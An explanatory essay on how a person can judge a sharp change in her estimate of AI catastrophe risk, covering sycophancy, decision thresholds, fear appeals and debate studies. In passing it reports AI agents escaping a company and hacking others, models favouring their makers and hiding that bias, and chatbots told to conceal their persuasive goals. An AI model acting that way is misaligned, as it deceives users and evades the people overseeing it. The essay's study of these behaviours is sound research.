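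These models are from 2025, and newer ones may drift less. *BeliefShift* (2026), a set of tests for long interactions, scores changes that follow evidence separately from drift under conversational pressure. A month of worried questions to one chatbot could have a similar effect to a long book. If the chatbot's estimate of AI risk rose over that month, Ruth could ask again in a new conversation, without the history, and see whether the estimate was still higher.

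### AI listeners as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use models to simulate human audiences, which would make it cheap to test arguments about AI risk. The nine-topic experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives reason not to rely on this method. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the persuading, 63.1% of human participants moved in the intended direction, compared with 93.7% of simulated voters. The gap was wider with GPT-4o (43.5% compared with 89.5%), but there was practically none with o4-mini.

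The same model, o4-mini, played every simulated voter, so the result may not hold for other models. The researchers also assigned each voter's starting opinion as a number, matching the spread among the human participants. A person who opposes nuclear power usually has reasons and perhaps friends who agree. The simulated voters had only the number, so it isn't surprising that they changed their opinions more easily than people did.

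Groups of models have a related weakness. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), groups of five AI agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies in 1,980 runs. Their discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones. But the groups started with only a third of the diversity of human assemblies, so five chatbots that agree on a 10% estimate of AI risk may never have disagreed much. The models' views also spread slightly further apart during discussion, while people's had converged. Flechtner also measured whether members who agreed about the considerations agreed to a similar extent about policy. Discussion improved this measure by 0.03 among the models, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and by 0.10 among people. Flechtner concludes that models can support human deliberation but shouldn't replace the participants.

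### How stable are models' own views on AI risk?

Kauk's median of 10% across 241 models came from a single English prompt, with no earlier conversation and no information about the user. Each model answered five times at each setting. Only about half of the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest occurred between runs. A single answer of 7% or 14% from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about that particular model.

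No published study seems to have measured whether these estimates change with the wording of the question, the user's known opinion or a good argument. Models' sycophancy on other subjects is a reason to expect that they would. Researchers could ask for an estimate after a user says, without giving reasons, that the risk is 5%, and again after a user says it is 40%. They could then repeat both versions with a good argument for the user's number, and with a plausible but flawed one. A model that can tell a good reason from pressure would barely change its estimate in response to the numbers alone. It would change its estimate more for the good argument than for the flawed one, whether the user was arguing for a higher or a lower risk.

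### Do developers' interests show?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's estimate of existential risk favours its maker, but there is evidence that some models favour their makers on related subjects. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did, after allowing for how favourable each model was in general. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The differences were too small to notice in one reply, and the study can't show whether anyone intended them.

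Forecasts about AI show a similar bias. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, although the user's choice of company should not affect the bubble. Claude models also favoured Anthropic when asked about the prospects for artificial general intelligence. GPT models showed no bias on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude's answers to the investment question often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the estimate was biased.

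It is hard to predict which way such a bias would push estimates of extinction risk, since AI companies have motives both to overstate and to understate the danger. A better test would be to ask models how likely each company's systems are to cause a catastrophe. If every model gave its own maker's systems a lower probability than other models gave them, that would show a bias toward the maker, whatever the true risk was.

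### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how the companies want their models to behave. Finke and Casper quote a Model Spec passage that forbids the assistant from ever steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The passage treats forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, so the assistant should help users explore without trying to influence their conclusions.

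Under the constitution, Claude should by default be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach" to political and social topics, so that people across the political spectrum can rightly see it as fair. Claude also should not give Anthropic's interests special weight when deciding how to help users. Finke and Casper consider the constitution's wording on influence weaker than OpenAI's and mostly about politics, though it acknowledges the risk of manipulation.

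The rule against selective emphasis covers filtered evidence, but a user can't detect a breach from one conversation. The ban on influencing conclusions is also hard to apply literally. If Ruth asks whether her reasons are any good, an honest answer will probably influence her. A model can still judge those reasons by the same standard whichever way her view has moved.

### Three replies to a reversal

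The morning after the dinner, Ruth writes to a chatbot that she used to put the risk at 5%, now puts it at 40%, and feels she finally understands the problem. She doesn't say why her estimate changed.

A flattering chatbot might reply: "It takes courage to change your mind about something this big. Some of the most respected people in the field share your concern, and 40% is a very reasonable place to be." The second sentence is partly true, but nothing in the reply depends on her reasons, because she hasn't given any. The same chatbot could congratulate her brother on reaching 5% and mention respected people who are calm about the risk.

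A chatbot trained only to resist pressure might say, "I'd be careful. Forty per cent is far higher than most experts would say, and people have always been afraid of new technology." This reply doesn't depend on her reasons either, though it sounds more independent. The same chatbot would warn her brother that he was being complacent.

A better reply would start by asking Ruth what changed: "Was it how capable you expect AI to become, whether it would pursue goals of its own, or whether people could stop it?" Suppose she says it was the third, because her friend told her about the agents that got loose from OpenAI and hacked other companies. The chatbot could then say: "That did happen, and it's a fair reason to worry more about control. The strongest counterpoint is that we might see incidents like this even if people later learn to prevent them. If things were going to turn out fine, how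 likely would you have thought an incident like this was?"

The answer to the last question gives one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. If Ruth would have put the chance of such an incident at 90% in a dangerous world and 60% in a safe one, the ratio is 1.5, and the incident alone should raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to about 7%. She may have other good reasons for the rest of the change, and the chatbot should ask about them and acknowledge any that are strong.

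The chatbot should treat her brother the same way. If he says he lowered his estimate to 5% because the engineer assured him that AI systems only do what people tell them, the escaped agents are the strongest point against that assurance. The chatbot would then be citing the incident to question his reassurance, after pointing out the incident's limits as evidence to question her alarm. This is consistent as long as it gives the incident the same weight in both conversations.

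If the chatbot always argued against a person's latest change of mind, it would favour whatever they believed before. Ruth's earlier estimate of 5% was only a number she half remembered from the news, so the chatbot should ask what that was based on too. The chatbot also chooses which opposing point to call the strongest, and Ruth can't see the ones it left out. She could ask for the best case on each side, but a model biased towards one side may argue one case better than the other.

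## Do high stakes change how much evidence a reversal needs?

Suppose Ruth had told her friend that his arguments didn't convince her, and he had replied, "But think what happens if I'm right." That might be a good reason to support safety measures, but it is no reason to think catastrophe more likely, because extinction would be just as bad however unlikely it was. The engineer could make the same mistake with her brother by listing diseases AI might cure, since those cures wouldn't make AI any safer. The probability of a catastrophe is a separate question from what to do about it, although some philosophers think the stakes affect belief as well as action.

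### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it pays when:

p > C/L

The threshold for supporting a precaution depends on its cost relative to the loss it would prevent. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%. Someone whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 5% should start supporting the precaution. Someone whose estimate rises from 5% to 40%, as Ruth's did, should have supported it all along, and her brother, whose estimate fell to 5%, should still support it.

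| Precaution | Threshold | Does going from 0.1% to 5% change the decision? | Does going from 5% to 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1/2,000 of the loss | 0.05% | No | No |
| Costs 1/100 of the loss | 1% | Yes | No |
| Costs 1/100 of the loss but removes only a tenth of the risk | 10% | No | Yes |
| Costs 1/5 of the loss | 20% | No | Yes |

The size of a reversal is therefore a poor guide to both its practical importance and the evidence it requires. Going from 0.1% to 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 53, four times Ruth's 12.7, though it is a much smaller change in percentage points.

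The rule follows from the principle of choosing the option with the best average result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies that principle to a skater who is 80% sure the ice on a lake will hold. The skater can't scale the risk to match that credence and must either go onto the ice or stay off it. Similarly, a company either releases an AI model or doesn't, so a change in credence matters to that decision only if it crosses the threshold between the two choices.

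The simple version assumes that the precaution always works and creates no new dangers. As the third row shows, justifying a precaution that removes only part of the risk requires a higher credence. The credence must also be an estimate of the risk without the precaution. The Harvard survey collected that estimate, but the survey behind Ruth's 5% did not.

C and L must also measure how much the outcomes matter, and money is a poor measure of that. Jeffrey notes that an even-money bet with an 80% chance of winning is attractive to a bettor of modest means for $1 but not for $1,000. People can disagree about L itself, for example over whether to count future generations. The rule also assumes that the only options are to act now or never. Waiting may be better, but only if good evidence will arrive in time to use it.

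### Do the stakes affect belief itself?

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't leave value judgments to other people. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

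Jeffrey replied that scientists should state probabilities without accepting hypotheses. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus doesn't specify who will get it. Giving it to children requires more confidence than giving it to pet monkeys, so no single level of confidence could suit both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. His argument is fair for published estimates, which have consequences of their own, but less convincing for Ruth's credence, since she can be 5% confident of something without accepting any claim about that number.

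Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a lax standard of statistical significance leads to more false alarms, and a strict one leads to more missed dangers. Scientists have to choose a balance between these errors, and Douglas thinks they should consider the harm each would do. Douglas agrees with Carl Hempel, who introduced the term, that values are not evidence for or against a hypothesis.

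The standard evaluators use for raising an alarm affects how much evidence the alarm provides. Suppose Amir thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Cautious evaluators would raise the alarm about 95% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, while strict evaluators would do so for 60% and 5%. An alarm from the cautious team has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and should raise Amir's credence to 21%. One from the strict team has a ratio of 12 and should raise it to 57%. Silence from the cautious team is more reassuring and should lower his credence to about 1%, compared with 4 or 5% for silence from the strict team. The cautious team may well have made the better choice, but Amir needs to know which standard it used. If he took its alarm at face value and then rounded his credence up to be safe, he would be counting the stakes twice, because the team had already allowed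 for them in its standard.

A more radical view, called pragmatic encroachment, is that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, start with W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who sends emigrants to sea in an old ship without inspecting it. They then imagine a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. We can reasonably say that the visitor knows this, because nothing depends on whether it is true. A shipowner with only that placard as evidence could not justify risking hundreds of lives. If knowing something means having enough support to act on it, the shipowner doesn't know that the ship is seaworthy, despite having the same evidence as the visitor.

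Jason Stanley defended a similar view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In his best-known example, someone's memory that a bank opens on Saturdays seems enough for knowledge when little is at stake, but not when missing a deposit would be a disaster. Critics reply that the stakes change only what the person should do. The shipowner might know as much as the visitor and still have a duty to inspect the ship. Or both might reasonably believe that the ship is seaworthy, but only the visitor should rely on that belief. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) look for a middle position, in which practical considerations still shift a kind of threshold for belief, but not in the way that encroachment requires.

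This dispute is about knowledge and outright belief, so it matters less for Ruth's change of probability. Even if Fantl and McGrath are right, she needs the same likelihood ratio to go from 5% to 40%. They might deny that her brother, at 5%, can say he knows that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but that would not entitle Ruth to believe that it will. "We can't be sure it's safe" and "it's probably dangerous" are very different claims, and someone who planned to give up a career or stop a useful technology because of the second would need strong evidence for it too. High stakes give both Ruth and her brother more reason to keep investigating, as the shipowner should have done.

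### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If L is large enough, C/L becomes so small that almost any credence exceeds it. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), using a name Yudkowsky had coined two years earlier. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward, without giving any new evidence, until it outweighs Pascal's doubt and Pascal hands over the wallet. Most people think something has gone wrong, though they disagree about what.

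At the credences people commonly report, arguments about AI risk don't work in the same way, although critics sometimes say they do. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and people routinely wear seat belts and buy insurance against much less probable losses. Even the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project, at about 0.1%, was not in Pascal's position. The project's lowest estimate, one in a million, is closer to it.

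The objection is stronger when the question is how much one person can do. Suppose a donation from Ruth would reduce the risk by one in a trillion. Counting only people alive today, it would save less than a hundredth of a life on average. If a campaigner also counted ten thousand trillion possible future people, the same donation would save 10,000 lives on average. Nearly all of that value would come from multiplying an enormous number by a tiny one that nobody can estimate reliably. An opponent could reply that the donation might have a similarly tiny chance of making things worse. That reply is much weaker against a 5% risk, because the opponent would need to identify a danger of comparable size on the other side.

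People may also report credences they don't firmly hold. Someone who says 5% because zero sounds arrogant may not be willing to act on that estimate. If Ruth's friend responded to each of her doubts by describing a worse catastrophe, he would be arguing like the mugger, even if the real risk was high. Her estimate should rise only if he gave her evidence.

### What the success of fear appeals shows

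A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation by describing what will happen if they don't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments with 27,372 people in 248 samples, comparing those who saw a fear appeal with those who saw a milder message or none. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If responses followed a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

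Messages that assured people they could follow the advice or that it would work had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 compared with 0.21). Advice to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, had the same advantage over advice to keep doing something. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 comparisons tested this. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

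*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later analysis of 158 comparisons, found a similar average effect of 0.31. Describing the recommended action as effective made messages work better, but telling people they could do it made no clear difference. Four-fifths of the messages were about health. The effect was close to zero on environmental topics, which may be more like AI risk because one person's actions make little difference. But Tannenbaum and colleagues had found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, so the difference between health and environmental topics is uncertain.

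Tannenbaum and colleagues count a message as effective if it persuades people, whether or not the danger is real, so their results don't show whether the fear is warranted. One study they include, by Smart and Fejer in 1974, tested warnings about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had little effect on people's intentions, but the warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, nearly six times the overall average. People had no experience of the fictional drug and no friends who used it, so they had nothing to check the warning against. They may have been reasonable to believe it, even though the danger did not exist.

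These experiments seldom show whether credences changed, because someone can decide to floss more without thinking gum disease any more probable. But their results suggest testing whether adding a promise that signing a petition will help to an alarming talk about AI risk raises listeners' credence in catastrophe. The promise is a good reason to sign, but not to think that catastrophe is more likely. If anything, an effective remedy should make catastrophe slightly less likely, so a rise would be due to something other than evidence.

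### The pull of reassurance

Clifford's shipowner went wrong in the opposite direction. His doubts about the ship made him unhappy. He reminded himself that it had survived many voyages, trusted in Providence and dismissed his suspicions about the builders until he sincerely believed it was safe. The earlier voyages were real evidence, just as years without an AI catastrophe are. But he wanted the doubts to go away, and an inspection would have been expensive.

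Experiments have found similar tendencies. In "Motivated Skepticism" (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students use a strip of paper to test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Those who believed their result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people, who were working for the researchers, ignored it.

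A companion's calm can be evidence that nothing is wrong, but not if the companion is calm only because everyone else is. Ruth's brother may have taken the engineer's cheerfulness as evidence of this kind. He also had a motive to believe the engineer, because it was comforting to expect to see his children grow up. If he would have checked an alarming claim from the engineer but accepted a reassuring one unchecked, he was applying a double standard. We can't tell from the research on fear appeals whether alarm or reassurance sways people more, because those studies tested only frightening messages.

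### Ignorance is different from chance

So far, a single number has stood for each person's view. Lohn argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that this hides the difference between chance and ignorance. In his example, someone about to roll a die has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How the die will land is a matter of chance, but the person is also ignorant of what is on the other three sides.

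They might put the probability of a star at 1/3, based on the sides they have seen. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so Belief, Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so Plausibility, or how much the evidence against a star leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between the two is due to ignorance and closes when all six sides are known.

Lohn thinks that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and suggests dividing a person's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is then the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against. Because this leaves out ignorance, Ruth's move from 5% to 40% could describe two very different changes.

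| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed Ruth, before | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Well-informed Ruth, after | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Mostly ignorant Ruth, before | 0.1% | 1.9% | 98% | 5% |
| Mostly ignorant Ruth, after | 2% | 3% | 95% | 40% |

The well-informed Ruth has reversed much of a settled view, while the mostly ignorant one has learned a little about a subject on which she had almost no evidence. Both changes need a likelihood ratio of 12.7, but a single fact can more easily be that informative to someone who knows very little. If the person with the die sees a fourth side and it has a star, the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Someone who already knew all six sides would learn nothing from seeing that side again. An observer therefore can't call Ruth's change too large without knowing what her 5% was based on. If it was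 based on very little, her new 40% would be fragile too, and she should be ready to move most of the way back to 5% if the next thing she learned was reassuring.

A small change can be misleading too. Her brother could study AI for a year, replace most of his ignorance with evidence, and still be at 5%. An observer who looked only at the number would think he had ignored the evidence.

Lohn also shows that two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could have equally little evidence for it and differ only in how much evidence they think there is against it. Someone could therefore become alarmed without learning of any new danger, just by coming to doubt the evidence against catastrophe. That change might be reasonable, but a critic should examine whether the person had good reason for the doubt instead of asking for proof of danger.

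The method has problems of its own. People may be no better at putting numbers on their ignorance than on the risk, and they have had less practice at it. The results also depend heavily on how analysts interpret and combine the answers. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe.

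*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* defends ordinary probabilities even for unique events, because they let people state their expectations more precisely and stake their reputations on them. Splitting up a probability doesn't fix a vague question, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that people use "p(doom)" for several different outcomes.

Decisions are also harder without a single number. After the dinner, the mostly ignorant Ruth has a Belief of 2% and a Plausibility of 97%. A precaution with a threshold of 1% would be worthwhile at either figure. If the threshold is 20%, she has to decide how to treat her ignorance. She could prepare for the worst that might plausibly happen, a policy that Jeffrey calls "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". But then she would also have to consider the worst that the precaution itself might plausibly do.

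## Which practices help people check a change of mind?

Ruth can check her new estimate in several ways before she acts on it. Researchers have tested some of these on subjects such as housing policy, COVID-19 and world events, but not on AI risk. The largest experiments tested warnings, and they show only that warned people are harder to persuade, not that they judge better.

### Warnings about persuasion

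In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Some participants first read a short notice saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

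The notice cut the average change in attitude by 48%, give or take 11 percentage points. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could have been due to chance.

The notice may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even without an argument. Some of the change among people who saw no notice was probably this kind of shift, which a notice couldn't have prevented.

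In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its goal, also roughly halved its effect on them. The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI.

In the conspiracy experiments, however, advance notice of the chatbot's aim made no detectable difference. That could be chance, because the group that got the notice was small. The wording may also matter. Orchinik and Rand's notice told people that someone wanted to change their minds and also that the information might be one-sided, which is a reason to discount it.

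A third possibility is that warnings work less well against specific facts. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a rod held out the flag on the Moon can't easily dismiss that fact by pointing to the chatbot's motive for mentioning it. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes. If so, a warning might weaken a chatbot's general case for or against AI risk more than its account of a particular incident.

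### Why resistance isn't enough

Suppose an honest chatbot moves people 10 points towards the better-supported view, and a misleading one moves them 10 points away from it. A notice halves both effects but doesn't help people tell the two kinds of chatbot apart. If eight in ten chatbots are honest, the average gain falls from 6 points to 3. If two in ten are honest, the average loss falls from 6 points to 3. The notice therefore helps people who mostly meet misleading chatbots and harms people who mostly meet honest ones.

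Neither experiment on AI warnings measured whether the warnings helped people tell accurate claims from misleading ones, which would have been difficult because the political questions had no agreed answers. Researchers could test this by showing the same warning before conversations with an accurate chatbot and a misleading one, on questions that fact-checkers can settle.

Older research gives some reason for concern. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people learned that someone was about to argue against their views. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was 0.92 on topics with immediate consequences for listeners, such as a new exam requirement at their own university, and close to zero on less pressing ones.

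When researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, the resistance disappeared, so it seems to have depended on thinking. But Wood and Quinn conclude that this thinking was biased, because people used it to support their own views and find objections. They also found no sign that a warning's effect depended on the strength of the message's arguments, though they had too few studies to rule this out. A person who expects catastrophe within five years might prepare rebuttals after hearing that the cheerful engineer is coming to visit, as might a sceptic before dinner with Ruth's friend.

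Warnings had the opposite effect before the message arrived. In 20 studies, people expecting to hear an argument moved towards it by 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was largest when they expected an expert, and it vanished if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people agree early so they won't feel gullible later. Ruth should therefore write down her starting estimate before she knows who she will hear.

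Teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques, called inoculation, may do more to improve discernment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only when researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from studies of posts and other fixed messages, not conversations.

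Correcting people's beliefs doesn't seem to teach them to judge claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with AI made people believe misinformation less but didn't give them a lasting ability to assess it on their own.

### Forecasting training and open-mindedness

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy directly, because the questions have answers within months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of tournaments that randomly assigned volunteers to less than an hour of training or to none. Each year, the volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers measured errors with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened.

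Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the first year, training lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.38, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between always assigning a 54% probability to the actual outcome and always assigning it 56%. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour and the gain lasted through a nine-month tournament.

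One lesson was to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases with known outcomes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues calculate that only about 13% of countries had such weapons, which should at least have made analysts pause. In the final year, forecasters who said they had used comparison classes made especially accurate forecasts, though they may have used them on easier questions.

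This lesson is hard to apply to AI risk because people disagree about what to compare AI with, as they did in the 2023 forecasting project. Ruth could use both earlier technologies and species that died out after humans arrived as comparisons, and see how much her answer depends on the choice.

She could also check how well calibrated she is. Someone is well calibrated if about 40% of the things they call 40% likely happen. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, Open Philanthropy had developers build a calibration game for its staff and made it public. By practising on everyday questions, Ruth might learn that she says 40% too readily, but she couldn't learn the right number for AI that way.

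The evidence for open-mindedness is less consistent. Actively open-minded thinking means looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists open-mindedness among the main predictors of forecasting accuracy, along with time spent deliberating and frequent updating. But Chang and colleagues found that scores on a measure of actively open-minded thinking didn't predict accuracy, whereas numeracy and training did. Neither result shows that trying to be more open-minded makes people more accurate. People can overrate their own open-mindedness, or be open only to arguments that support one side.

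### Listening to two sides

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people in the US, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, questioned either two opposed AI advisers or a single one, and then judged again. The single adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisers and fell from 61% to 60% with one.

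The reason is clearer when right and wrong first answers are separated, as the study's figures allow.

| | Wrong first answers that people corrected | Right first answers that people gave up |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 46% | 31% |
| Two opposed advisers | 45% | 15% |

Adding an opponent halved the harmful changes of mind without reducing the useful ones. With two advisers, people were about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, compared with one and a half times with a single adviser. If AI risk were similar, Ruth would learn much more from a change of mind after a proper exchange between two sides than from one after dinner with her friend.

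But scientific papers could settle the COVID-19 claims, and the advisers could cite those papers. Two advisers also had a clear advantage over one only among people with mainstream beliefs. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change too, but only with AI judges, so those results don't show how people with strong views on the climate would respond.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, which makes their participants more like Ruth. They ran five experiments with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single copy barely changed accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started below what guessing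 would achieve, so part of its rise may have been due to chance.

People who felt sure after a debate were more likely to be right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of answers after the debate were right, compared with 75% among people who were at least 85% confident. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve accuracy. Combining people's separate answers, with more weight for confident people, gave the highest overall accuracy, at 65%. Ruth might therefore do better to have a few people read the same debate and write down their answers separately than to discuss it with them. She also has reason not to leave the judging to a chatbot, because debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate.

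Two copies of one model debating AI risk might both leave out the same consideration. Whoever words the question can also give one side an advantage. "Will AI certainly kill everyone?" favours the engineer, and "Can anyone prove that AI is safe?" favours the friend.

### Considering the opposite

People can also argue the other side themselves. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, people read studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Those told to be as fair and unbiased as possible still favoured studies that supported their own view. Asking others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result reduced the bias much more. Lord and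 colleagues had only 150 participants, and none of them were judging AI risk.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Now that Ruth is at 40%, this bias probably favours her new view, and she may remember her friend's arguments as better than they were.

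Considering the opposite can also reduce the influence of a number someone has suggested. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that even experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing reasons why it might be wrong. If her friend mentioned 90% early in the evening, Ruth could list reasons why that might be too high before settling on her own estimate.

A short list of objections may work better than a long one. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it so hard that the actual outcome seemed more inevitable to them. Ruth knows little about AI, so if she can't think of a good objection to her friend's case, she may just not have read one. A person can also cheat by choosing weak objections. The question "Would I have accepted this argument if it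 had reassured me?" is harder to cheat on and amounts to a private version of the symmetry test.

### Practices with little testing

Several other practices have much less evidence behind them, although people have used some in debates about AI risk. Participants in the 2023 forecasting project wrote down cruxes and summarised each other's views, but the project had no comparison group and the two sides stayed far apart.

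People who write down their cruxes in advance can later check their reactions against a record instead of relying on memory. Suppose that a year before the dinner, Ruth had given a 20% chance that AI agents would escape from a company and hack others within the year. She had also written that she would go from 5% to 10% if it happened and to 3.75% if it didn't. These forecasts are consistent because their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 5%. When her friend told her about the escape, her note would have supported a rise to 10%, and she would have needed other reasons for the remaining 30 points.

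The note shouldn't bind her, because people can be wrong about how they would react to something they can't yet picture. She could also cheat by describing events too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they happened. Or she could let an incident raise her estimate without letting its absence lower it, but checking the average would reveal this.

Another practice is to state the other side's case so well that its supporters accept it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. If Ruth can't describe the case against 40% in terms the engineer would accept, she probably changed her mind before she understood that case. She should try the same with her friend's case, because if she can't explain his argument the next morning, it may not have been what changed her mind. But people can pass by memorising phrases or by asking a chatbot to write the summary. They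 can also pass and still disagree, as the 2023 project showed.

Double crux is a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit, developed for two people who disagree. They look for a smaller question, called a crux, that they also disagree about and whose answer would change either person's mind about the main one. Ruth's friend and the engineer might choose to investigate whether companies could reliably shut down an AI system that resisted. The technique works poorly when a view rests on many small considerations, because no single answer would change it. A fluent speaker could also steer the conversation to the question he has prepared best, and a polite partner might accept it as a crux when it isn't one.

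Waiting before acting on a new view or announcing it should help if a mood caused the change, since moods pass. But people don't necessarily use the time to think. In the studies Wood and Quinn reviewed, a gap of several minutes between a warning about a persuasive message and the message itself seemed to increase resistance only when the topic already mattered to people. A belief can also fade because someone forgot a good argument, or grow stronger because they forgot that its source was unreliable. Psychologists call the second case the sleeper effect.

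Waiting is easy to abuse as well. Ruth's brother could postpone an alarming conclusion for years but accept a comforting one overnight. Setting a date in advance, and using the same delay for both, would prevent that. Precautions that are worthwhile at both the old and the new estimate don't need to wait. Ruth can usually delay an announcement, which leaves her freer to change her mind again because she won't yet have a public position to defend.

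### Checking Ruth's 40%

When Ruth gets home from dinner, she could combine these practices as follows:

1. She writes down both estimates, exactly what they are estimates of, and everything she remembers that moved her, including her friend's distress.
2. She picks a date a week away, and does nothing public or costly before then.
3. She crosses out anything that bears only on how terrible a catastrophe would be or on how her friend felt.
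4. She looks up each factual claim, asks how her friend came to choose it, and groups together claims that share a source.
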